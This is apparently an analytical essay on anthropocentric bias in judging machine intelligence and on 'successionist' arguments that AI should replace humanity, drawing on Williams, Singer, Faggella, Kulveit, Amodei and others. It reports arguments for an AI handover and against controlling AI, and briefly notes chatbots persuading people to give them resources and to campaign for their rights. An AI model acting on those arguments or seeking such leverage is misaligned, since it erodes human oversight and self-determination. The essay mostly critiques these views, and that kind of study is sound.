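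The comment also rejects the idea that intelligence requires a body, calling it an anthropocentric bias and arguing that people would recognise intelligence in an alien who communicated only by radio. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story found this puzzling because the comment's own definition is human-centred. If general intelligence means doing almost everything that humans do with their minds, some of which involves controlling a body, then the alien may be intelligent without having general intelligence. Story's objection shows that people who believe in machine intelligence can also change the test when it becomes inconvenient.

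The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the same discussion, objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. A large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test but would not be intelligent. Maudlin thinks that knowing how engineers built a chatbot is relevant evidence and not a bias. In the same way, a shopper who can usually recognise fruit at a glance would need to look harder after learning that the shops were full of imitations. His argument is a strong reply to anyone who treats behaviour as the only evidence, but it does not show that actual chatbots resemble the table, which could not answer questions that nobody had stored.

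*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to Nature, makes a more sweeping objection. Engineers know that language models work by predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what they do without assuming intelligence. On this view, a machine would show general intelligence only if it behaved in ways that this mechanism could not fully explain. But a complete account of how any system works will explain its behaviour, so no machine could meet the condition. People couldn't meet it either if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely, yet they would be no less intelligent.

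Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal instead to what "general intelligence" used to mean. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals in a wide range of environments. They say the models of early 2026 fell short because they lacked lasting goals and depended on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. Some of these shortcomings could disappear with the next generation of models, so critics who cite them have to keep testing new models.

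### When a test deserves replacing

Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, so every test relies on something easier to observe as a proxy. A pass is strong evidence of intelligence only if a system without it would probably fail. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{general intelligence})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{no general intelligence})}.$$

Suppose someone in 1979 thought a generally intelligent machine would have a 0.9 probability of beating everyone at chess, and any other machine a 0.01 probability. The ratio of these probabilities is 90, so a win would raise a 1 per cent belief that the machine was generally intelligent to about 48 per cent. After studying Deep Blue, the same person might raise the second probability to 0.5. The ratio would then be 1.8, and a win would raise the 1 per cent belief to only 1.8 per cent. This person would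 have lowered the value of chess as a test without trying to protect human pride.

The argument that chess is a poor test of intelligence works because separate evidence showed that Deep Blue lacked general intelligence. It could not say what checkmate is, for example. Without such evidence, it would be circular to conclude that a test is bad because a machine passed it and machines have no intelligence, and no result could then count in a machine's favour.

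TIME's *How Hard Is Chess* uses arithmetic to defend revising the tests. People need their minds to do sums, but when a calculator does them, we conclude that sums can be done without a mind. This argument is persuasive for calculators, which can do nothing else, but it becomes less persuasive as one machine passes more kinds of tests. Each task might be possible without intelligence, but it is harder to believe that a system could do nearly all of them without it.

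Developers can also make a good proxy unreliable by training models for it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that as more money has come to depend on benchmark scores, developers have more often trained models on the benchmarks themselves or on very similar questions. A pupil who has memorised last year's exam will score well on it whether or not he understands the subject, and the obvious way to find out is to give him a new exam.

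### Three checks on a new standard

Three checks help distinguish an honest revision from a defensive one. The first is whether anyone stated the new criterion before machines met the old one. A critic who thinks of it afterwards may have chosen it because machines fail it. Chollet's objection passes this check easily because he made it several years before ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues' three levels do less well because, in their view, models had already reached two of them by the time they were published. But researchers sometimes discover what is wrong with a test only when something passes it, so a late criterion is suspect but not necessarily wrong.

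The second check is whether people apply the criterion equally to humans. In the experiment on logical reasoning in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, some participants were first taught how to judge an argument. They gave the AI's text an average of 3.46 and the person's 3.78, while the other participants gave them 3.56 and 4.20. Instruction halved the gap, mostly by lowering the rating of the person's text, since the AI's rating hardly changed. The uninstructed readers may have been too kind to the human writer, or they may have mistaken a pleasant style for good logic.

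*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) tries to build equal treatment into its criterion for intelligence by proposing features that bees, people and machines could all have, such as trying out several options and revising them. Another feature is engagement with uncertainty, which the paper illustrates with bees that wait for a quorum before choosing a nest, people who recognise a badly posed question, and models whose confidence matches their accuracy. It says that present systems display only some of these features.

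The third check is whether the criterion predicts anything. Davis thought that Deep Blue's real weakness was that it could not step outside the game and consider it from a higher level, as Kasparov could. This view correctly predicts that the machine could do nothing except choose moves. It also explains how Kasparov found the machine's weak points in 1996, though Davis allowed that a later machine might win at chess without this ability.

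| Criterion | Stated beforehand? | Applied equally to humans? | Predicts anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought requires consciousness (Searle) | Yes | Yes, if other people are conscious | Little about what machines can do |
| Intelligence is more than trained skill (Chollet) | Yes | Yes, people can try the same unfamiliar tasks | Yes, trouble with unfamiliar tasks |
| Music and literature require a soul (Hofstadter, 1996) | After chess, but before machines wrote either well | Hard to tell, since most people never compose | Yes, that soulless machines will write badly |
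| Behaviour must exceed what the mechanism explains (Vannacci) | Only in reply to the claim of success | No | No |

A criterion for thought can be correct even if it is little help in predicting what a machine will do next. Searle, for example, may be right that thought requires consciousness. But such a criterion gives no reason to expect machines to remain less capable than people.

### Bias in the research itself

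Researchers can be biased even when nobody changes the test. Millière and Rathkopf call the mistake of treating every failure as proof of a missing ability "auxiliary oversight". In one of their examples, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' grammar in two ways. They asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence, and they measured directly which sentence each model gave the higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because the first also requires an ability to make judgements about grammar.

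Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone needed larger jars for their glow sticks. After a few steps of internal processing the model favoured "jars", but after more steps it correctly favoured "glow sticks". In both examples the researchers removed the obstacle and the model improved. Without such a test, one could blame any failure on an obstacle rather than a lack of ability.

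Mechanistic chauvinism is Millière and Rathkopf's name for dismissing an ability because the method isn't the human one, as with their imagined model that adds in an unfamiliar way. Neel Nanda and colleagues found a real procedure of this kind in 2022, in a small network that had learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using the rule

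$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

Hardly anyone adds the hours this way, but the method works for sums that the network has never seen.

A similar problem affects arguments about how models learn. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people learn through their bodies and through shared social practices, while a text-based model learns only from the written traces of them. It takes this as a further reason to think such models can't reason in a human way. That may well be true, but a network can get the right answers without working in a human way, as the one that adds with angles does.

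The philosopher Cameron Buckner named another bias "anthropofabulation" in 2013, in work on comparisons between humans and other animals. It combines a human-centred definition of an ability with an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform. The animal or machine then has to meet a standard that few people could. One example is the argument that language models can't be intelligent because they sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which people also do.

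The remedy is to measure what people actually do, and sometimes they do better than the machines. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. Because the experiment compared the models with actual people rather than an idealised standard, it is good evidence of a weakness in those models.

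People can also make the opposite error, anthropomorphism. In 1965 McCorduck watched the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov try Doctor, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. When he typed that he was feeling a bit tired, the program returned a question about why he thought he was feeling a bit tired. Yershov knew he was typing to a computer, but he soon confided his worries about his wife and children. McCorduck described the scene as a connection between two minds. Doctor mostly turned people's own words into questions, so the critic who answered "that's not thinking" would have been right about it.

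Kasparov may have made the same error about Deep Blue. In TIME's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he says he first glimpsed artificial intelligence when the machine offered him a pawn, a move he called "wonderful and extremely human". A human player might give up the pawn on instinct, but a computer that searched far enough ahead could make the same move because it had seen how to win the pawn back.

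Correcting for either anthropomorphism or anthropocentrism can produce the other. The dispute over letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet may be an example. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that the counting these puzzles require hindered people less than models, because people could look back at the alphabet. If so, a test meant to prevent anthropomorphism led to an anthropocentric conclusion.

Researchers who look inside a model to judge it more fairly can make the opposite mistake if they hope to find human-like reasoning, and see it where there is none. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside, but they warn that researchers can find what looks like a meaningful feature in a large network even if the network makes little use of it. To check whether the model uses a feature, researchers can alter it and see whether the model's answers change.

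## Whether preferring a human future is a prejudice

Even a perfect test of machine intelligence would not settle whether machines ought to take over from humans. A person can consistently expect superintelligence and oppose giving it control of society. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, did both in a November 2026 post, writing that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

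Some people who share Wang's forecast think objections like his are a prejudice. They accuse people of bad values, specifically normative anthropocentrism, whereas Turing accused people of believing something false out of pride.

### From Peter Singer to Larry Page

In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", according to Sigal Samuel's Vox essay *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Page thought people should let digital minds take over. Musk disagreed, although he accepted that machines could far surpass people. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an Axios report that Musk has believed for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors".

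Page's accusation is a label, but one can build an argument for it from the principle behind the word. *Science and Speciesism* gives the principle as equal consideration for comparable interests, whatever the species of those who have them. Singer applied it to animals. Extended to machines, the argument is:

1. Comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whatever species their owners belong to.
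2. What a being is made of matters no more than its species.
3. Machines could one day have interests comparable to ours, and perhaps far more of them.
4. So a future that belonged to such machines could be as good as a human one, or better.
5. Anyone who accepts this and still prefers the human future must prefer it only because it is human.
6. To prefer it for that reason is a prejudice.

The first two premises are plausible, at least for pain. If a machine really suffered, it would be hard to explain why being made of silicon made its suffering matter less. The third is a factual claim, and a chatbot's talk about its own wishes is poor evidence for it, given the mimicry argument. But the premise is only that some machine could have interests one day.

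The fourth premise goes well beyond Singer's principle. Equal consideration means giving a machine's interest in continuing to exist the same weight as a person's comparable interest. It doesn't allow the machine to take the person's place, since the person's interests count too. To reach the fourth premise, someone has to add up the good in each possible future, regardless of who enjoys it, and compare the totals. A utilitarian may be willing to do that, but many people who oppose cruelty to animals are not.

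The fifth premise leaves out reasons that have nothing to do with species. Billions of people are alive now, and they would lose everything if humanity went extinct. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted to replace humanity would probably have to use force or trickery.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given another such reason. Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* says Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees believed humans would and should safely hand authority over to AI. The company disputed this. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes a reply in which Amodei said that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it produces better decisions than democracy.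 He thinks people should not give up self-determination for efficiency even if those advocates were right, and he said that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Someone who would refuse to be ruled by an unelected human genius can refuse to be ruled by a machine for the same reason, without being a speciesist.

Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei has said this consistently, but doubts that it describes what will happen. He argues that no AI company has a stable plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligent machines, and that the only way to avoid a handover without risking something at least as bad is not to build them. If he is right, a company could disapprove of a handover and still cause one.

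Amodei's argument covers rule without consent, but succession could be slow and voluntary. Suppose that over several centuries people preferred the company of machines to having children, until no humans were left. Nobody would have lost the right to self-government. Someone who still thought this outcome terrible would need another reason, and that reason might well be that the successors weren't human. The charge of speciesism applies most clearly to that person, and whether it is fair depends on the sixth premise.

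### What successionists say for themselves

Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the writer David A. Price calls people in the AI industry who accept such an outcome the "cheerful apocalyptics". Samuel met some of them in September 2025 at a New York symposium on the "worthy successor", an AI so good that people would want it to replace them. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. One researcher from a major AI company told her that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

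Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the symposium, bases his case on consciousness. He suggests that the capacity for experience and moral value may be the most precious thing in the universe, and compares it to a flame that humanity carries. He thinks that if AI could carry the flame further, and have kinds of experience that people cannot imagine, people should consider letting it. He told the audience that it would be a mistake to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". Elsewhere he has described a successor that would be "above man as man is above rodents".

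Other successionists compare future machines to children. Kulveit quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called them our "mind children", "built in our image and likeness, ourselves in more potent form". Kulveit also quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton: "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled". Sutton's remark is an argument against controlling AI, but people can accept it without welcoming human extinction, just as parents can let their children grow up without agreeing to be killed by them.

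The argument from family also conflicts with the charge of speciesism. Favouring machines because they are our offspring means favouring them for being related to us, which is what critics of speciesism object to. If kinship does count, then human children have at least as good a claim to the future as mind children. Faggella's argument avoids this problem because it would apply equally to a worthy successor from another planet. But it depends entirely on the successor being conscious, since a brilliant machine that felt nothing would not carry consciousness forward.

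Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, appeals to physics instead. He says that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into more entropy (roughly, disorder), and that people should help this along. He has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But a tendency in nature is not good merely because it exists, and if producing entropy were the goal, explosions would count as good.

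The British philosopher Nick Land, who inspired an older form of accelerationism, comes closest to Turing's charge of pride. Science and Culture's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), which is hostile to Land, quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê as saying that Land aims to "critique human narcissism". Lê asks why we keep believing that the universe revolves around us. But a person can reject that belief and still not want to die.

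Another argument is that resisting the technological revolution is pointless. Kulveit quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it. If they were right, opposing the revolution would achieve little, but that would not be a reason to think its results would be good.

### How sure one would have to be

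Faggella's argument is tempting partly because the possible gain is so large. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and a machine future is worth $k$ if the machines are conscious and nothing if they are not. If they are conscious with probability $q$, replacing humanity now has an expected value of $qk$. With $k=1000$ and $q=0.01$, that is 10, so replacement looks ten times better than keeping humans, even though it has a 99% chance of destroying everything of value.

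But people could first try to find out whether the machines are conscious, and replace humanity only if they are. Suppose that waiting costs a share $\delta$ of whatever value follows. The expected value is then $(1-\delta)(qk+1-q)$, and waiting is better than replacing humanity now when

$$\delta < \frac{1-q}{qk+1-q}.$$

With the same numbers, waiting is better if it loses less than about 9 per cent of the value. Someone who thought the machines were as likely as not to be conscious would accept a loss of only about 0.1 per cent. The calculation can favour waiting even though it gives humans no special weight. However, it assumes that people could eventually find out whether the machines are conscious, which nobody currently knows how to do.

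The calculation also treats the choice as one between humans and machines. If a machine civilisation would be worth a thousand times as much as ours, it could probably leave the Earth to humans and lose very little. Kulveit points out that humanity could still become much wiser and make the decision then. He also warns against taking an AI's persuasiveness as a sign of moral insight, since some chatbots already persuade people to give them resources and campaign for their rights.

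A worthy successor to humanity might choose not to replace us. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) discusses imaginary aliens who are more intelligent and more moral than we are. It argues that if humans can think of a rule against interfering with less developed civilisations, such aliens would surely think of it too, and would not experiment on us. A machine's willingness to exterminate us would therefore be some evidence that it wasn't morally superior, though the argument doesn't prove that a morally superior machine would spare us.

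### Williams and the missing point of view

In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death, the English philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the premise that preferring humans because they are human must be a prejudice. He distinguished being important from being important to someone. Many Christians believed that humans mattered absolutely because God cared about them. People who lose that belief may conclude that humans hardly matter. Williams thought Bertrand Russell had done this when he wrote about the tiny Earth and the pitiless universe. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, was less impressed by the size of the universe.

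According to Williams, people who feel insignificant in this way think that humanity has failed a test of cosmic importance, but there is no such test, and the universe has no opinion of us. Human lives matter from a human point of view, and people who put humans first can simply mean that humans matter more to them. Samuel makes the same reply to Faggella's invitation to ask "cosmic questions". In her view, value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us."

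A critic may answer that "to us" is not a reason, any more than "because he's white" is. Williams replied that when people hear there are human beings in a burning building, they send help without asking how clever they are. Singer and others would base such decisions on properties such as rationality and self-awareness. Williams asked why those properties should count if being human does not. If they count because people value them, then being human counts too, because people also value that. If they count because a world that contains them is simply better, whoever is judging, then the argument again relies on the cosmic point of view.

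Williams may have claimed too much here. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of notes on the essay, objects that critics of speciesism don't need a cosmic point of view either. A person who says that humans are no more important than other animals also speaks from a human point of view. Successionists can make the same argument, since their preference for a universe full of blissful machines is a human preference too, though an unusual one.

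Williams's argument therefore works against successionists who claim to have discovered that humans don't matter, but not against those who simply prefer machines. The disagreement with the second group is about values, and preferring a human future is no more a mistake than preferring a machine one.

Williams also attacked the utilitarian model of unbiased judgement, an imaginary "ideal observer" who knows of all the suffering in the world and cares about it equally. Williams thought that anyone who took on so much suffering would find it unendurable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu replied that the observer would take on all the happiness too. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by suggesting that the happiness would be little comfort to a being in such torment. But a judge can be unbiased without taking on the suffering,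 just as a hospital manager can give every patient's pain equal weight without feeling any of it.

### The friendly aliens

Near the end of his essay, Williams imagined aliens who could talk and reason with us. He thought the case would be easy if they came to eat us, because we wouldn't need to discuss their rights before fighting back. In a harder case, the aliens are fairly good-looking, benevolent and reasonable, and have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities.

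These aliens do not kill anybody. Grau's summary adds a version in which they remove humans altogether, which is closer to the successionists' proposal. But the milder case is a better test of principle, because people would not need to refuse in order to survive.

Williams expected humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians probably collaborating. He thought the resisters' call to "Defend humanity" would be a moral appeal, like that of a people defending its way of life. He called the value behind it loyalty to one's species. People already rely on this value, as when they hear of the burning building, but they seldom have to name it, because no other creature on Earth could claim a similar loyalty to its own species.

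Williams thought that once reasons ran out, the remaining question was "Which side are you on?" He also warned that "hopes for self-improvement can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred". This suggests self-hatred as a motive for successionism, the opposite of the pride that Turing blamed for disbelief in thinking machines. But Williams was discussing people who want to purify humanity, and he offered no evidence about anyone who wants to replace it.

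Machines differ from the aliens because people can decide whether to build them. The aliens already exist and have interests that humans must take into account. A machine that nobody builds has no interests, so declining to build a successor does it no wrong, however happy it would have been. Once conscious machines exist, they resemble the aliens much more closely.

Savulescu tested loyalty to the species by supposing that half of the people we know turn out to be made of silicon. He expected that we wouldn't mind much, and concluded that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that this shows only that biological classification doesn't matter to us, because we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human in the everyday sense of belonging to the kind of creature whose life we share. This is a good reply, but if sharing a life is enough, people who grow up with machines might one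 day count them among "us" and extend their loyalty to them.

### Whether the same reasoning excuses racism

Savulescu's most serious objection is that a racist could use Williams's defence. The racist might admit that white people have no cosmic importance, and say only that they matter more to him. He can then ask why "she's one of us" needs further justification when "us" means his race, if it needs none when "us" means humans.

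Williams noticed that people defend racism and the preference for humans differently. Racists have usually felt obliged to offer reasons, such as the supposed stupidity of the people they mistreated, and those reasons were false. People who rescue humans from a fire don't cite any fact about them beyond their being human. Savulescu replied that this difference is an accident of history, because racists could stop offering reasons too. Grau says that Williams was describing how prejudice has worked, not how it must work. But Williams admitted that the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice, and a person can be racist without making false claims about anyone's intelligence.

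A second difference is that victims of racism can demand a justification and reject it, whereas a pig cannot. Williams therefore thought that the only question about animals is how we should treat them. This difference is a much weaker defense of preferring humans to machines, because a chatbot can already produce arguments for its own rights, even if it does so by copying, and a conscious machine might mean them. Williams said that anyone who thought the only question about the talking aliens was how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

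An acceptable loyalty probably differs from racism in what people use it to justify. A small nation that refuses to let a powerful neighbour absorb it is not necessarily racist, but it would be if it enslaved a minority. If machines are conscious, the same distinction can apply to them.

| What humans might do | Who would lose | Closest human parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to build a successor | People whom it would have helped, but no machine | A couple who choose not to have a child |
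| Resist machines that try to replace us | The machines | A nation defending its independence |
| Keep machines as servants against their will | The machines | Slavery |
| Ignore a machine's pain because it isn't human | The machine | Racism |

Species loyalty can reasonably support the first two choices. It doesn't excuse the last two, so people who want a human future still have to take the interests of conscious machines seriously. The second choice has limits, just as a nation's right to defend itself doesn't permit it to do anything it likes to its enemies.

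### Worth that does not depend on ability

Few ethicists defend speciesism openly. *Science and Speciesism* names Williams and, more recently, Shelly Kagan as defenders of some version of it. The main alternative is personism, which gives special moral weight to persons, whatever their species. Williams quotes the philosopher Michael Tooley's definition of persons as beings that can see themselves as continuing over time.

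Personism would give a self-aware machine the same standing as a human adult. It would also deny that standing to newborns and people with severe dementia, which many people find unacceptable. But even personism doesn't imply that machines should replace us. Tooley's definition sets a threshold, and humans who have reached it remain persons however far a machine exceeds it.

Williams made a similar point about the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that people who justify eating animals because animals are less intelligent would have to let much more intelligent aliens eat people. Williams replied that a meat-eater may care about how much an animal understands, not how far its intelligence falls below ours. Faggella's comparison with rodents has the same weakness. A machine might be as far above humans as humans are above mice, but humans would still understand what they were losing.

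Religious accounts of human worth usually don't depend on intelligence. In Christian teaching, God made humans in his own image and cares about each of them, including those who can't reason. Williams notes that even Martin Luther, who thought humans wretched and fallen, never doubted that their fate was of absolute importance. A superintelligent machine could not take this status from humans by outperforming them. It would be a much greater threat to the sense of dignity of people who had come to base it on humanity's intellect instead of its place in the universe.

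Pope Leo drew on this tradition in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he wrote that in the age of AI "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". This answers the successionists only for people who share his faith, because it relies on the idea that human beings have absolute importance, which Williams rejected. It also doesn't rule out machines having a similar worth. As Turing said in reply to the theological objection, God could presumably give a soul to a machine.

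Successionism can itself resemble a religion. Verdon has called effective accelerationism a "meta-religion". Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares the futures described by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with the end of the world in Jewish and Christian texts, where upheaval comes before paradise. This resemblance may help explain why people find such forecasts appealing, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong.

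A secular person can also value humans for something other than ability. Parents would not exchange their daughter for a cleverer child, for example. However, they love a particular person who already exists, so their love is a much stronger reason against replacing the people alive today than against changing who lives a thousand years from now.

Samuel thinks that defenders of humanity have neglected that longer future. She objects to treating "human" as a fixed category, because people have always changed themselves. Farming, for instance, changed the human diet, which reshaped human jaws. She cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who rejects what she calls "the naive version of humanism". But Vallor is not a successionist. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she argues that calling AI "superhuman" leaves out what is most important about being human.

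If humans may change, people have to decide how much change still counts as survival. According to The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humanity could either fade away after serving as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or work out how to merge with it. More recently he said that his company wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The article argues that people who had uploaded their minds to computers would be so different from us that they would amount to a new species. Bakewell, in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be "Human"*, rejects both merger and extinction because in both, present humanity is something to leave behind.

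Williams's idea of loyalty doesn't settle where to draw this line, but it gives us a reason to ask whether we and future people would recognise each other as our own, rather than whether they would score higher than us. It also matters who gets to choose. A biologist at the New York symposium told Samuel that only a select group of humans would make it through the transformation, and the people left behind would have good reason to call that replacement.

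### Why successionism spreads

Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true and asks why people adopt it. He argues that it relieves distress. People who build AI and have heard that it may destroy humanity want to think of themselves as good, but fear that their work is dangerous. Psychologists call the discomfort of such a conflict cognitive dissonance. He also cites grief at the prospect of becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe, the wish to be on the winning side, and the habit of assuming that progress is good.

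Successionism relieves all these feelings at once. On this view, the builder is a hero, history is on the builder's side, and the future will be good even if it has no people in it. Kulveit compares the process to evolution. People constantly recombine old ideas, such as the expanding circle of moral concern or the notion that machines are our children, and the combinations that comfort people most are likely to spread. He expects the pressure to be greatest among those who work closest to advanced AI.

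This is a plausible account of a temptation, but Kulveit offers no measurements. He also names other beliefs that would relieve the same tension, such as "the risk is not that high" or "it's better if the good guys develop AGI". His theory therefore predicts that anxious builders will believe something comforting, but not that this belief will be successionism.

Readers of Kulveit's essay raised a more basic objection. One said that many successionists have reasoned about consciousness and value, and that explaining their conclusion by their feelings ignores whether the reasoning is any good. The same reader added that one could just as easily explain fear of AI by the thrill of having secret knowledge about the fate of the world. Another complained that people have always accused their opponents of believing what is convenient, and that talk of cultural evolution only makes the accusation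 sound scientific.

Kulveit replied that questions about value and the distant future are so hard that a clever person can find a profound-sounding argument for almost any answer. In such a field, he thinks, feelings have more influence on what people believe. He added that hardly any philosophers accept the kinds of successionism he describes. His point about feelings is a fair reason for caution, but it applies to every view about the distant future, including his own belief that successionism is false and dangerous. As with Turing's charge of pride, a suspicious motive for holding a view does not show that the arguments for it are wrong.

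Researchers could test Kulveit's explanation by surveying people who build AI. If he is right, successionism should be more common among those who think their work is dangerous than among those who think it safe, because only the first group has much distress to relieve. People who leave the industry should also become less attached to successionism. The survey would be useful whatever it found, because so few people can build these systems. Qureshi reports that the writer Jasmine Sun worries that safety policy will be hard to advance while prominent people in AI can't agree that humans should stay in control.

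## Whether human-centredness explains disbelief in machine successors

Kulveit tried to explain why some people welcome machine successors. Turing said others refuse to believe in them because they want humans to be superior. Showing that he was right requires evidence that doubters doubt because they put humans at the centre, and would doubt less if they stopped. Finding that doubters tend to put humans at the centre isn't enough. Old people, for example, may go to church more and use computers less than the young without either habit causing the other.

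### What would show that it does

Researchers could begin by asking a large group of people how likely machines are to surpass humans by a certain date. They would also measure how strongly each person believes in human exceptionalism ($H$), how much each knows about AI ($K$), and other traits such as age and religion ($R$). A simple model of the answers is

$$\text{forecast} = a + bH + cK + dR + \text{error}.$$

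If human-centredness causes disbelief, $b$ should be negative. Among people who know the same amount about AI and are otherwise alike, those who believe more strongly in human exceptionalism should give lower probabilities.

A negative $b$ would not show the direction of causation. Someone convinced by technical arguments that machines can't think may conclude that humans are special. Controlling for knowledge can also hide part of the effect if exceptionalists avoid reading about AI because the subject annoys them.

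An experiment would deal with both problems by changing people's exceptionalism and seeing whether their forecasts change too. Suppose that researchers show a randomly chosen half of the participants a film about the abilities of crows and apes. It lowers their average exceptionalism by half a point on a seven-point scale, and raises their average forecast from 40 to 43 per cent. The estimated effect of one point of exceptionalism is then

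$$\frac{43-40}{0.5} = 6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This is right only if the film affects forecasts solely by lowering exceptionalism. A film about crows might also affect them by teaching people that a small brain can solve hard problems, which is a reason to expect more from machines. Researchers would need to lower exceptionalism in several quite different ways and check that the results are similar.

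Researchers would also need a suitable scale for human-centredness. *Development of the beliefs in human nature uniqueness scale* describes one that psychologists tested in seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants, and *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) notes that it is often used to study attitudes to AI. But it measures how far a person denies that social robots could have the features people consider the hallmarks of being human. Anyone who thinks machines will never reason like people is likely to score high on it, whatever the reason for their opinion, so correlating it with disbelief in machine successors would partly mean correlating a belief with itself. A better scale would cover humans and other animals but not machines.

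A study would also have to separate descriptive from normative anthropocentrism. People who believe that nothing could match the human mind have reason to think machine successors unlikely. The belief that humans should stay in charge gives no such reason, and those who hold it may even rate successors as more likely because they are watching for rivals. If one scale mixed the two beliefs, their effects could cancel out.

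### The nearest evidence

Apparently nobody has yet published a study that measures human exceptionalism, speciesism or mind–body dualism (the belief that mind and body are distinct) along with how likely the same people think machines are to surpass us. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, say that psychological studies of the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself, are "virtually nonexistent". The closest studies measure something else in place of these beliefs or the forecast about machines.

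The closest study is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. It asked them when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. It also tested whether age, gender, religiosity, politics or use of generative AI predicted the date by which a person thought this at least 50 per cent likely. Only use of generative AI significantly predicted the date among the researchers, and none of the factors did among the public, so religiosity was not a significant predictor in either group.

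| How often the researcher used generative AI | Researchers | Median year for a 50% chance of AI subjective experience |
|---|---|---|
| Once or twice, but not now | 27 | 2088 |
| Every few months | 19 | 2055 |
| About monthly | 44 | 2050 |
| About weekly | 93 | 2050 |
| About daily | 92 | 2048 |
| More than once a day | 151 | 2043 |

These results are a weak test of whether belief in human specialness makes people doubt that machines could have minds. One would expect such an effect to show up here, since many religions teach that humans have souls and machines presumably don't. But a few people gave extremely distant years, which pulled the average for the first group in the table out to 2349, and such outliers can easily hide a modest effect of religion. Half of the questionnaires also asked people to name a year and did not allow "never", the answer the firmest disbelievers would have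 wanted to give. And religiosity is a poor substitute for belief in human specialness, because an atheist can be quite sure that nothing will ever equal the human mind.

Other studies measured how people felt about AI. *God or the Machine* (2026) reports that more religious people were more anxious about AI in a representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and that religiosity also went with more negative attitudes among 411 religious Americans. The researchers tested whether moral views, an aversion to playing God, and belief that God created humans in his own image helped to explain the link. In the study by Coelho and colleagues, 159 Americans rated the likely consequences of the singularity, and more religious participants rated them as worse. The correlation was 0.21, so religiosity accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation ($0.21^2 \approx 0.04$). Neither study's result measures disbelief,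 because people who dread the singularity may well think it is coming.

AI can also affect religious belief. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences, and reports that learning about AI reduced religious conviction. So if a survey did find that believers in machine successors were less religious, learning about AI might have made them so.

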